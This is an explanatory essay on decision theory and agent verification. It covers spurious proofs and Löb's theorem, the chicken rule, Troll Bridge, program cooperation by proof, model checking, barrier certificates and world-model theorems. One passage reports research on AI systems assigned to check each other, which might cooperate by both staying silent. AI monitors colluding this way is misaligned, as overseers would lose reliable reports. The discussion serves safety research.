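| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protected the agent against a badly wrong prior. It did no better than using an accurate prior, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times higher. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how likely and how harmful such errors in the prior are, which the agent by assumption cannot estimate.

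### What depends on the choice of theory

A verifier doesn't need a decision theory to check the payoffs, the predictor's record, the arithmetic and the average winnings of people who chose each option. But two verifiers who agree on all of this can still reach opposite verdicts on a buyer who accepts the adversarial offer. Both calculate that buyers lose $0.25 on average, and that one box was worth at least $0.50 if the buyer's beliefs about the seller's prediction are held fixed. To judge whether buying was rational, they have to decide which of these numbers should guide a choice.

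Verifiers also have to decide what they are evaluating. A verifier who uses causal decision theory can approve of taking both boxes and still criticize the agent for not having become a one-boxer earlier. A verifier who examines the buyer's decisions one at a time may approve of his paying $0.20 on Monday, given what he will do on Tuesday. But a verifier who examines his plan for both days will reject it, because refusing both offers costs nothing.

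A verifier can sometimes check a decision without choosing between evidential and causal decision theory. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only half the time, both theories favor taking two boxes, so the verifier can certify that choice under either. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the theories disagree, and the verifier can certify only that one-boxing is correct under evidential theory and two-boxing under causal theory.

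## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own decision?

An agent that knows its own program can sometimes prove what it will choose, and the proof can lead it to reject its best option. In the standard example, the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Some reasonable-looking programs take the $5, even though the problem involves no predictor and no uncertainty.

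### An agent that searches for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe such a program. It has its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It reasons in a *formal system*, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, Peano arithmetic can also express claims about programs and its own proofs.

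The agent spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. We would expect the search to find no such proof, since $10 is more than $5. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes 5.

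### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be any sentence, and write □P for "P is provable". *Löb's theorem* states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

According to Löb's theorem, a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for those P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because we might expect a *sound* system, one that proves only true sentences, to accept this sentence for every P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Then the sentence amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This also makes it hard for an agent to justify trusting its later reasoning.

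Löb's theorem matters for decisions because an agent can make a sentence true by acting on a proof of it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes someone who can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill himself, worth −100. He follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I will do it, and otherwise I will drink coffee". Because he would act on such a proof, he can prove "if it is provable that I will kill myself, I will do it". By Löb's theorem, he can then prove that he will kill himself, and so he does. Proving that you will do something is no reason to do it, but the five-and-ten agent's rule has the same effect less obviously.

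### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5.
3. The environment pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. In logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true.
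5. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the code of the agent and the environment, so the formal system can carry them out. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It is a valid proof that an option is bad, but it holds only because the agent does not take that option. Searching for longer does not help, because the agent would still find the proof.

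### Proof length and proof order

Steps 2 and 8 assume that the agent finds a proof if one exists. An agent with limited time finds only proofs up to a certain length, so the derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem that also limits proof length. Such a version exists, and the programs that cooperate by proof, described below, rely on it. Giving the agent an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence has a proof of any length also avoids the issue.

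The agent above takes 5 if it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default, so it also treats its options unequally. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both options pay, then take the option with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it soon finds the obvious one, that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 10, and takes 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only because the environment is so simple. In an environment that pays the same amounts but is much harder to predict, the obvious proof is long, while the spurious proof stays short because it doesn't require working out what the environment would do if the agent took 10.

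*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines an agent that searches for the payoff of each option separately. To derive the failure for this agent, the system must be able to prove that if "10 pays 0" has a proof, the agent finds it before any proof that 10 pays something else. This cannot hold for every search order, because the same argument would then prove that the agent takes 10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

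In Benson-Tilsen's model, an agent with the imaginary device goes down a list of possible payoffs for each option and records the first one it can prove. The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the one at the top of the list. If the system proves a false payoff for an option, it can also prove that the agent will not take that option. Every payoff for that option then becomes provable, including the one at the top. The agent takes the $5 if the list for $5 starts with 5 and the list for $10 starts with 0, but it takes the $10 if both lists start with 10.

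### Valid steps, bad choice

Every step of the derivation is valid, and P is true. The mistake is to use P to compare the two options. "If the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is a *material conditional*, which is false only if the agent takes 10 and does not get 0. To choose well, the agent needs a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would happen if it took 10.

Once the system has proved that the agent takes 5, it can also prove "if the agent takes 10, it gets a million" and "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10". These sentences don't contradict each other or P, because together they imply only that the agent does not take 10. So they give no information about what the $10 bill is worth.

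Agents that use probabilities can have the same problem. To find the expected payoff of taking 10, they divide by the probability that they will take 10. If they are certain that they won't, the formula gives 0/0. Levi's weak thesis would avoid this, since it forbids an agent to assign probability 0 to an option while still choosing. But standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own deterministic code should already be certain of its act.

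A verifier who checks only whether proofs are valid can therefore approve a bad choice. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that takes an action if someone outside gives it a valid proof that the action is best. A malicious supplier can give it a spurious proof that passes the check. A verifier could detect the problem by running the environment with a different program that takes 10 and seeing that the environment pays 10.

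### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix that researchers call the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some option. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that option.

With the chicken rule, a proof that the agent doesn't take 10 would make it take 10. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system contains no such proof. This blocks the derivation above, which leads to one. The agent treats proofs about itself much as Scriven's contrapredictive person treats predictions.

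The lists in Benson-Tilsen's model can have the same effect. Suppose each list starts with an imaginary payoff higher than any real one. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some option, it could also prove that the option has this imaginary payoff. The agent would then take an option because the system had proved something false about it, which a sound system can't do. The agent therefore finds only true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent of this kind is guaranteed the best result, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if every list starts at or above the best possible payoff.

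Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the rule unsatisfactory. It works by deliberately limiting what the agent can know about itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any option that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the option's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal.

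### Uncertainty and random exploration

Real machines can malfunction, so an agent could never be completely certain what it will do next. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95 per cent. The uncertainty may also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. It may then always go left for this reason alone, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

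A more deliberate approach is *random exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes an option at random. If it faces similar choices often enough, it sees the results of each option. But it must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate kind of case and ignore what they show about its ordinary choices.

Exploration also shows only what happens when the agent takes an option unpredictably. The would-be security guard could wrongly learn from a rare random theft that a policy of stealing is profitable.

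### Separate counterfactual values

A further repair, proposed in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, removes the agent's own reasoning from the hypothetical case. For each option, the agent considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it takes that option without further thought when it reaches this decision. The agent then tries to prove which copy would do best. The copy that takes the $10 really does take it, so the system can't prove that this copy gets $0. The agent finds payoffs of $5 and $10 and takes the $10.

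One reader commented that this repair works by restoring the boundary between the agent's decision and everything else, as in Alexei's video game. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a similar method gives correct values in the five-and-ten problem, but wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor may have read the agent's original program, so replacing only the agent in front of the boxes with a copy that takes one box would not change the prediction. The agent would then conclude, like a causal reasoner, that it should take both boxes.

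### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the chicken rule can cause a different failure. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth +10, and wading across is worth 0. But if the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, and the payoff will be −10.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so an agent that relied on one could prove that any option was best. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a simple agent for a similar problem. Adapted to the bridge, this agent crosses if it can prove "if I cross, I get +10" and wades otherwise. It tests the best payoff first, in line with Benson-Tilsen's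 result.

Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved "if I cross, I get +10".
3. The system can retrace the agent's successful search, so it also proves that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the payoff is both −10 and +10.
4. The system is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
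5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent wades. Demski considers this choice reasonable, because the agent crosses only if it has a proof that the bridge is safe, and such a proof would require arithmetic to prove its own consistency. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up.

In a version with probabilities, the choice itself looks wrong. The agent gives probability 0 to everything it can disprove. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0 (the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

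Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10. Crossing then has a lower expected payoff than wading, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Again, if "crossing gives −10" is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing gives −10 and wades.

If the agent thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it never makes this calculation. It would still wade if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, because it is certain that crossing leads to the explosion, and even a tiny loss is worse than the 0 it gets for wading.

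Random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll also counts it as a dumb reason. Demski reports, without proving it, that a learner that gradually discovers logical facts may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

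### Is the agent's reasoning mistaken?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the agent's decision not to cross. The commenter argues that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove that, so the bridge blows up, and the agent should not cross.

Demski agrees that this reasoning isn't obviously mistaken, but he doesn't find it obviously sane either. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares it to a chess player who considers a move by thinking "if I played that, I would be insane, so the rest of my moves would be terrible". The player may then avoid the move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it. Players should first work out what the move would lead to without assuming that they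 are insane.

The commenter asked in reply for a case in chess where an agent would make this mistake. Demski does not claim that such cases are common. He uses the bridge to test theories of counterfactuals, and he acknowledges that the test may be too hard for any theory to pass.

He also compares the agent to the evidential reasoner who avoids smoking because smoking would be a sign of the cancer-causing lesion. The agent avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic. Both add the act to what they know and work out what follows, as if they had observed the act rather than chosen it.

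The defense works best for the purely logical agent, which cannot weigh risks. It is much weaker for the agent that uses probabilities, which gives up a likely gain of 10 to avoid a loss that can be as small as we like. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent's sentence about crossing is true only because it doesn't cross, just as the five-and-ten agent's sentence about the $10 bill is true only because it takes the $5.

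No proposed fix is widely accepted. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that the proof may not work for an agent whose beliefs follow logic only loosely. But making that agent's beliefs follow logic more closely, which should be an improvement, could lead it to a much worse decision.

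### Cooperation by proof

A proof that makes itself true can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently both get 0.

Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then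 cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Löb's theorem suggests that two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other, although we might expect both to defect because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. Let φ be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, so φ is true. The theorem then suggests that φ is provable.

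Since the programs can't search forever, this argument needs a bounded form of the theorem. Write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be the version of φ for programs with limit k. Suppose the system proves, for all k above some number, that

□ₖφ(k) → φ(k)

Then, for every k above some threshold, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. Two copies of DupocBot with a large enough k therefore cooperate.

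Earlier versions of this theorem assumed that the system could confirm any proof with a second proof whose length was at most proportional to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit for their own system, where the second proof's length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the first's. This is enough because the argument applies this limit only to proofs that are very short compared with k. The search would still take far too long, so they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

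Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its formal system is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. If two players both use DupocBot and one switches to a program that defects, that player gets 0 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between the programs, although it is not one in the original game.

### When the same mechanism produces defection

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than DupocBot. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists by the same theorem. The table shows what each program does when k is large enough.

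| Opponent | DupocBot's move, opponent's move | CupodBot's move, opponent's move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | cooperate, cooperate | cooperate, cooperate |
| Always defects | defect, defect | defect, defect |
| DupocBot | cooperate, cooperate | cooperate, defect |
| CupodBot | defect, cooperate | defect, defect |

How DupocBot and CupodBot act against each other was an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solve it for their proof system, in which swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. These searches mirror each other, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which cannot happen if the system is sound. Both searches therefore fail,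 so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in earlier work that closely resembles the five-and-ten failure. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues gave an example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program. A proof of the quoted sentence would make DIMCID defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole sentence would be true whatever the opponent did. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and DIMCID defects.

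### What remains open

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code, but Lean checks every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning. Readers still have to check ten definitions to make sure the theorems mean what they should.

In a collection of twelve programs, this method settles 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about proof length. If an opponent cooperates only because its own search for a proof of up to k symbols fails, DupocBot needs a proof that the search fails. Nobody knows in general how long such a proof has to be, and it may be longer than k symbols.

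Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that were mixtures of eight of the programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population started as a random mixture and ended in full cooperation. This result assumes that the proofs in the unsettled pairings are too long to find. When the proofs were assumed to be short enough to find, about 96 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation.

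They also varied how much programs know about their opponents. Each program received probabilities for which program it was facing, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperated if the probability of facing a program it would cooperate with was high enough. When the required probability was 80 per cent and the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only if they knew exactly which program they faced. The sharp threshold also depends on the assumption about the unsettled pairings, and results from eight short programs are a poor guide to how large AI models would behave.

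Cooperation between the programs is not always what their users want. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check each other's work. If each system has an incentive to report the other but both do better by keeping quiet, mutual cooperation means that neither reports anything. Letting the systems read each other's code could then make the check less reliable.

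## Does checking a decision require predicting future states?

Whether a verifier needs to forecast how 1,000 drivers will react to the traffic service's announcement "B is faster" depends on what the verifier wants to establish. To show that the announcement follows from the service's beliefs and goals, the verifier needs only those and the service's program. To show that no trip will take longer than 30 minutes, the verifier needs to know only that there are 1,000 drivers, because a road that carried all of them would take 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes. But to show that the announcement is the best one available, the verifier has to estimate what drivers would do after each possible message.

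### Checking a choice against the agent's beliefs

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a way to check programs that replace a human pilot or operator. They argue that nobody can fully verify such a program together with its surroundings, because the real world is continuous and unpredictable. A model of the surroundings would also contain assumptions hidden from its users. They therefore check only the part of the program that makes decisions.

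This part keeps explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. A plan specifies what to do when some event occurs while certain beliefs are on the list.

The usual safety requirement is that nothing bad ever happens. In the logic that Dennis and colleagues use, □ means "at every future moment" (not "is provable", as it did for Löb's theorem), so the requirement is □¬bad. They replace it with

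□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is a little stricter than the paraphrase, because an agent with no belief either way satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula. In both versions, the aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

The verifier first lists everything that can reach the agent from outside, such as sensor reports and messages. A *model checker*, a program that works through every possible run of another program, then tries every combination of these inputs at each point where they can change. In one test of a car, the combinations included a driver braking and accelerating at the same time. The verifier doesn't need to know which combinations are likely or how the surroundings respond to the agent. If the list is complete, the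 check covers every possible response, because a response can reach the agent only through its inputs.

### Satellites and a rescue robot

One case study concerns a program that flies satellites in formation. A ground station can communicate with a satellite in low orbit for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the satellite has to handle many problems itself. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If one line breaks, the program should switch to the other.

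Dennis and colleagues first assumed that no thruster could break. They showed that if the satellite always obtains a route when it requests one, and following the route always works, the satellite will eventually believe that it is holding its place in the formation. The model checker examined 33 states in ten seconds. They then allowed any of the three thrusters to break and proved a weaker claim, that the satellite will eventually believe either that it is holding its place or that a thruster is broken. For this proof, the model checker examined 16,609 states in 1 hour 19 minutes.

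The check also found mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a report of a newly broken thruster after it had aborted the manoeuvre, or for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for these cases.

A simpler example shows the limit of the method. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. The model checker confirmed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will actually find the survivor, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays in one place. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the robot and the survivor might never be in the same square at the same time. A survivor who hears the robot and crawls toward it would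 break that assumption.

Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. They see an advantage in stating assumptions about the world in the theorem, where users can question them. But such a check can approve a harmful decision, such as the traffic service's announcement when the service wrongly believes that hardly anyone will change roads.

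The agent may have to predict the future even if the verifier does not. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, studies systems that always choose the action they believe is best, which requires them to simulate their options on a model of the world. In her example, a car wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will have passed in time, but if it is slow, the two will collide. The turning car believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its sensor swaps the two colors at a distance. It therefore mistakes a slow car for a fast one at first and plans to turn in front of it.

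The plan follows correctly from the car's beliefs, which include its forecast of the other car's movements. A verifier could confirm this without making its own forecast, but it would then have approved a plan that leads to a collision. In the example, the car sees the true color as it gets closer and changes its plan before it has to turn.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A program can check every possible run of another program, although *Rice's theorem* appears to forbid it. The theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

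Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can tell whether any given program ever announces "B is faster". We could use it as follows.

1. Take any program P and an input for it.
2. Write a new program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then announces "B is faster".
3. The new program makes the announcement if and only if P eventually stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore tell us whether P stops.

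Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program stops. The same argument rules out a general checker for "never takes an unsafe action" and for nearly any other property a verifier might check in arbitrary code.

The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or checking every program of a restricted kind. Dennis and colleagues assume that a run passes through only finitely many states, so a search of all of them must end. Rakow proves that if there are finitely many possible beliefs and worlds, one can decide whether a system could always act on what it believes best and still reach its goals. Programmers can also write a program together with a proof of its safety, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

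A verifier that must handle arbitrary programs can accept only those it has proved safe. DupocBot treats its opponents this way, defecting unless it finds a proof that they will cooperate. If its proofs are sound, the verifier will never accept an unsafe program, but Rice's theorem implies that it will reject some safe ones or search forever.

In practice, finite programs can still be too large to check. When Dennis and colleagues tried to include the conditions for repairing all three thrusters, the model checker could not finish in a reasonable time, so they let only one thruster break. Faster methods could help with this problem, but not with the limit set by Rice's theorem.

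### Staying within limits

Dennis and colleagues also checked a cruise control program. They proved that it accelerates the car only when the distance to the car in front is recorded as safe. They took their definition of a safe distance from Loos and colleagues, who had proved that keeping this distance prevents collisions. The formula for it uses the positions and speeds of both cars, limits on how hard cars can brake and accelerate, and the longest possible reaction time. The proof covers any braking or acceleration by the driver in front within those limits, at any moment, so using the formula does not require predicting what that driver will do.

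Proofs of this kind rely on an *invariant*, a condition that no allowed step can change from true to false. If the condition is true at the start, it therefore remains true at all later times.

Suppose a central bank wants to keep its currency near a target. Let x be the currency's distance from the target today, in cents. The bank's trading moves the price by u, and everyone else's trading moves it by w. Tomorrow's distance is then

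x' = x + u + w

The bank always pushes the price halfway back to the target, so u = −x/2. Other trades move it by at most one cent either way, so |w| ≤ 1. This gives x' = x/2 + w. If x is between −2 and 2, then x/2 is between −1 and 1, and adding w gives a number between −2 and 2. So |x| ≤ 2 is an invariant, and a currency that starts within two cents of its target will stay there.

The verifier has not predicted the price on any day. The proof holds whether the price stays two cents too high for a year or swings between too high and too low every week. Two cents is the smallest limit that works for this rule. If the price can be off by up to c cents today, it can be off by up to c/2 + 1 cents tomorrow, which is no more than c only if c is at least 2.

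### When the disturbance responds

Now suppose that traders notice the bank's interventions and bet against them. For each cent by which the bank moves the price, they may move it by up to k cents more, so that |w| ≤ 1 + k|u|. If the price is c cents from the target, the bank moves it by c/2, and the worst possible distance tomorrow is

c/2 + 1 + kc/2

This is at most c if c(1 − k)/2 is at least 1, so for k below 1, the smallest limit the rule preserves is 2/(1 − k).

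At k = 0.5, the old limit of two cents fails. When the price is two cents too high, the bank pushes it down by one cent and traders may push it up by 1.5, leaving it 2.5 cents too high. A limit of four cents holds, because when the price is four cents too high, the bank pushes it down by two cents and traders push it up by at most two. At k = 1, a price at the limit c can be c + 1 cents off tomorrow, so the rule preserves no limit.

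If the bank pushes the price all the way back to the target each day (u = −x), the smallest preserved limit is 1/(1 − k), as the table also shows.

| Traders' response k | Limit if the bank corrects half the distance | Limit if it corrects the full distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 cents | 1 cent |
| 0.5 | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| 0.9 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 or more | none | none |

When k is 1 or more, no other rule would help either. Whatever push u the bank chooses, the worst distance tomorrow is |x + u| + 1 + k|u|. The push can reduce the distance by at most |u|, but it lets traders add at least that much back, so the worst distance is at least one cent more than today's. The verifier can therefore reject every rule without examining them one by one.

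For this check, the verifier needs an upper limit on the response, not a prediction of it. It does not have to know which traders will react, when, or in which direction. Overestimating k makes the certified limit wider than necessary but still correct, while underestimating k may lead the verifier to certify a limit that fails. Old records may not reveal an underestimate. For example, when the price is 0.2 cents from the target, the bank pushes by 0.1 cents, and a response of k = 0.5 adds at most 0.05 cents to the ordinary movement of up to one cent.

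An invariant can also cover future decisions, such as those of the bank's next governor, if a rule limits them in advance.

### Barrier certificates

Many systems change continuously, so there is no next step to check. For these, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a function B that assigns a number to each state of the system. In the simplest version, B is a *barrier certificate* if it meets these conditions:

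- B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or less in every state where the system can start.
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever the disturbance does.

For the system to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise from zero or less to more than zero. The third condition makes this impossible. The verifier does not have to calculate the system's path, or even the set of states it could reach.

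Prajna and Jadbabaie also cover systems that jump from one state to another. For these systems, it is enough that whenever B is zero or less before a jump, it is also zero or less afterwards. In the currency example without a response, B(x) = x² − 4 meets this condition, since it is zero or less exactly when the price is within two cents of the target.

They also propose a weaker version of the third condition, which requires only that B not be increasing at points where it equals zero. More functions pass this test, but as stated it also passes some that should fail. Suppose x increases at a constant speed of 1 and B(x) = x³. At x = 0, the rate of change of B is zero, so B passes. Yet the system moves from x = −1, where B is negative, to x = 1, where it is positive. B fails if the verifier requires that it not increase anywhere.

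The disturbance may depend on the state here too. The verifier can assume a limit on a total over time that links the disturbance to the state, rather than a limit on the disturbance at each moment. Engineers use such limits to represent parts of a system that nobody has modeled. They may not know how a part works, but they know that its total reaction cannot exceed some multiple of what set it off. In the currency example, k plays a similar role.

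Finding a barrier certificate is generally hard, and so is confirming that a proposed function is one. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a certificate that is also a polynomial. The computer turns each condition into the requirement that some polynomial is never negative, then tries to write that polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the work grows at a manageable rate as the number of variables increases. The verifier learns little from a failed search, because the system may be safe even if no certificate of this form exists.

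Sometimes the disturbance has no firm limit, for example because very large shocks are possible but rare. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances, where it gives an upper limit on the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state.

### Finding the best option

A guarantee that a system will stay within limits does not show that a decision is good. With 1,000 drivers on two roads, A and B, the average trip takes between 20 and 30 minutes however the drivers divide. That range holds whether the traffic service announces that A is faster, announces that B is faster or says nothing, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer any of the three. To recommend saying nothing, the verifier has to estimate that the average trip will take 20.4 minutes if the service says nothing and 21.6 if it announces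 that B is faster.

A verifier can sometimes compare two options using only the limits on their outcomes. Suppose the service could close road B. All drivers would then take A, and every trip would last 30 minutes. The average trip can't be longer than that with both roads open, so the verifier can reject the closure without knowing how drivers would divide between them. But this works only if the worst result of one option is at least as good as the best result of the other. Usually the ranges overlap, and the verifier needs an estimate for each option, including those that nobody will try.

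### World models in capable agents

An agent that reliably picks good options seems to need estimates of future states too. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals must have learned how the world works. Many researchers have hoped to avoid this by building capable agents that react directly to what they observe.

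In this setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows the current state. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions and does not randomize. A *world model* is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate the probability p of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

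√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch with an unknown probability p. We ask it to pull the lever 100 times and to choose, with its first move, whether success means the hatch opening at most r times or more than r times. A perfect robot picks whichever is more probable. As we raise r from 0 to 100, it therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of openings. If it switches at about r = 30, we can infer that p is about 0.3 without looking inside the robot.

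Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later relaxed two of the other assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can observe only in part. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, and the resulting estimates are less accurate.

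The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also applies only to environments where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Such an environment can respond to the agent's actions but not to its policy. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the chance that the opaque box is full depends on how the agent decides, so no fixed probability describes it.

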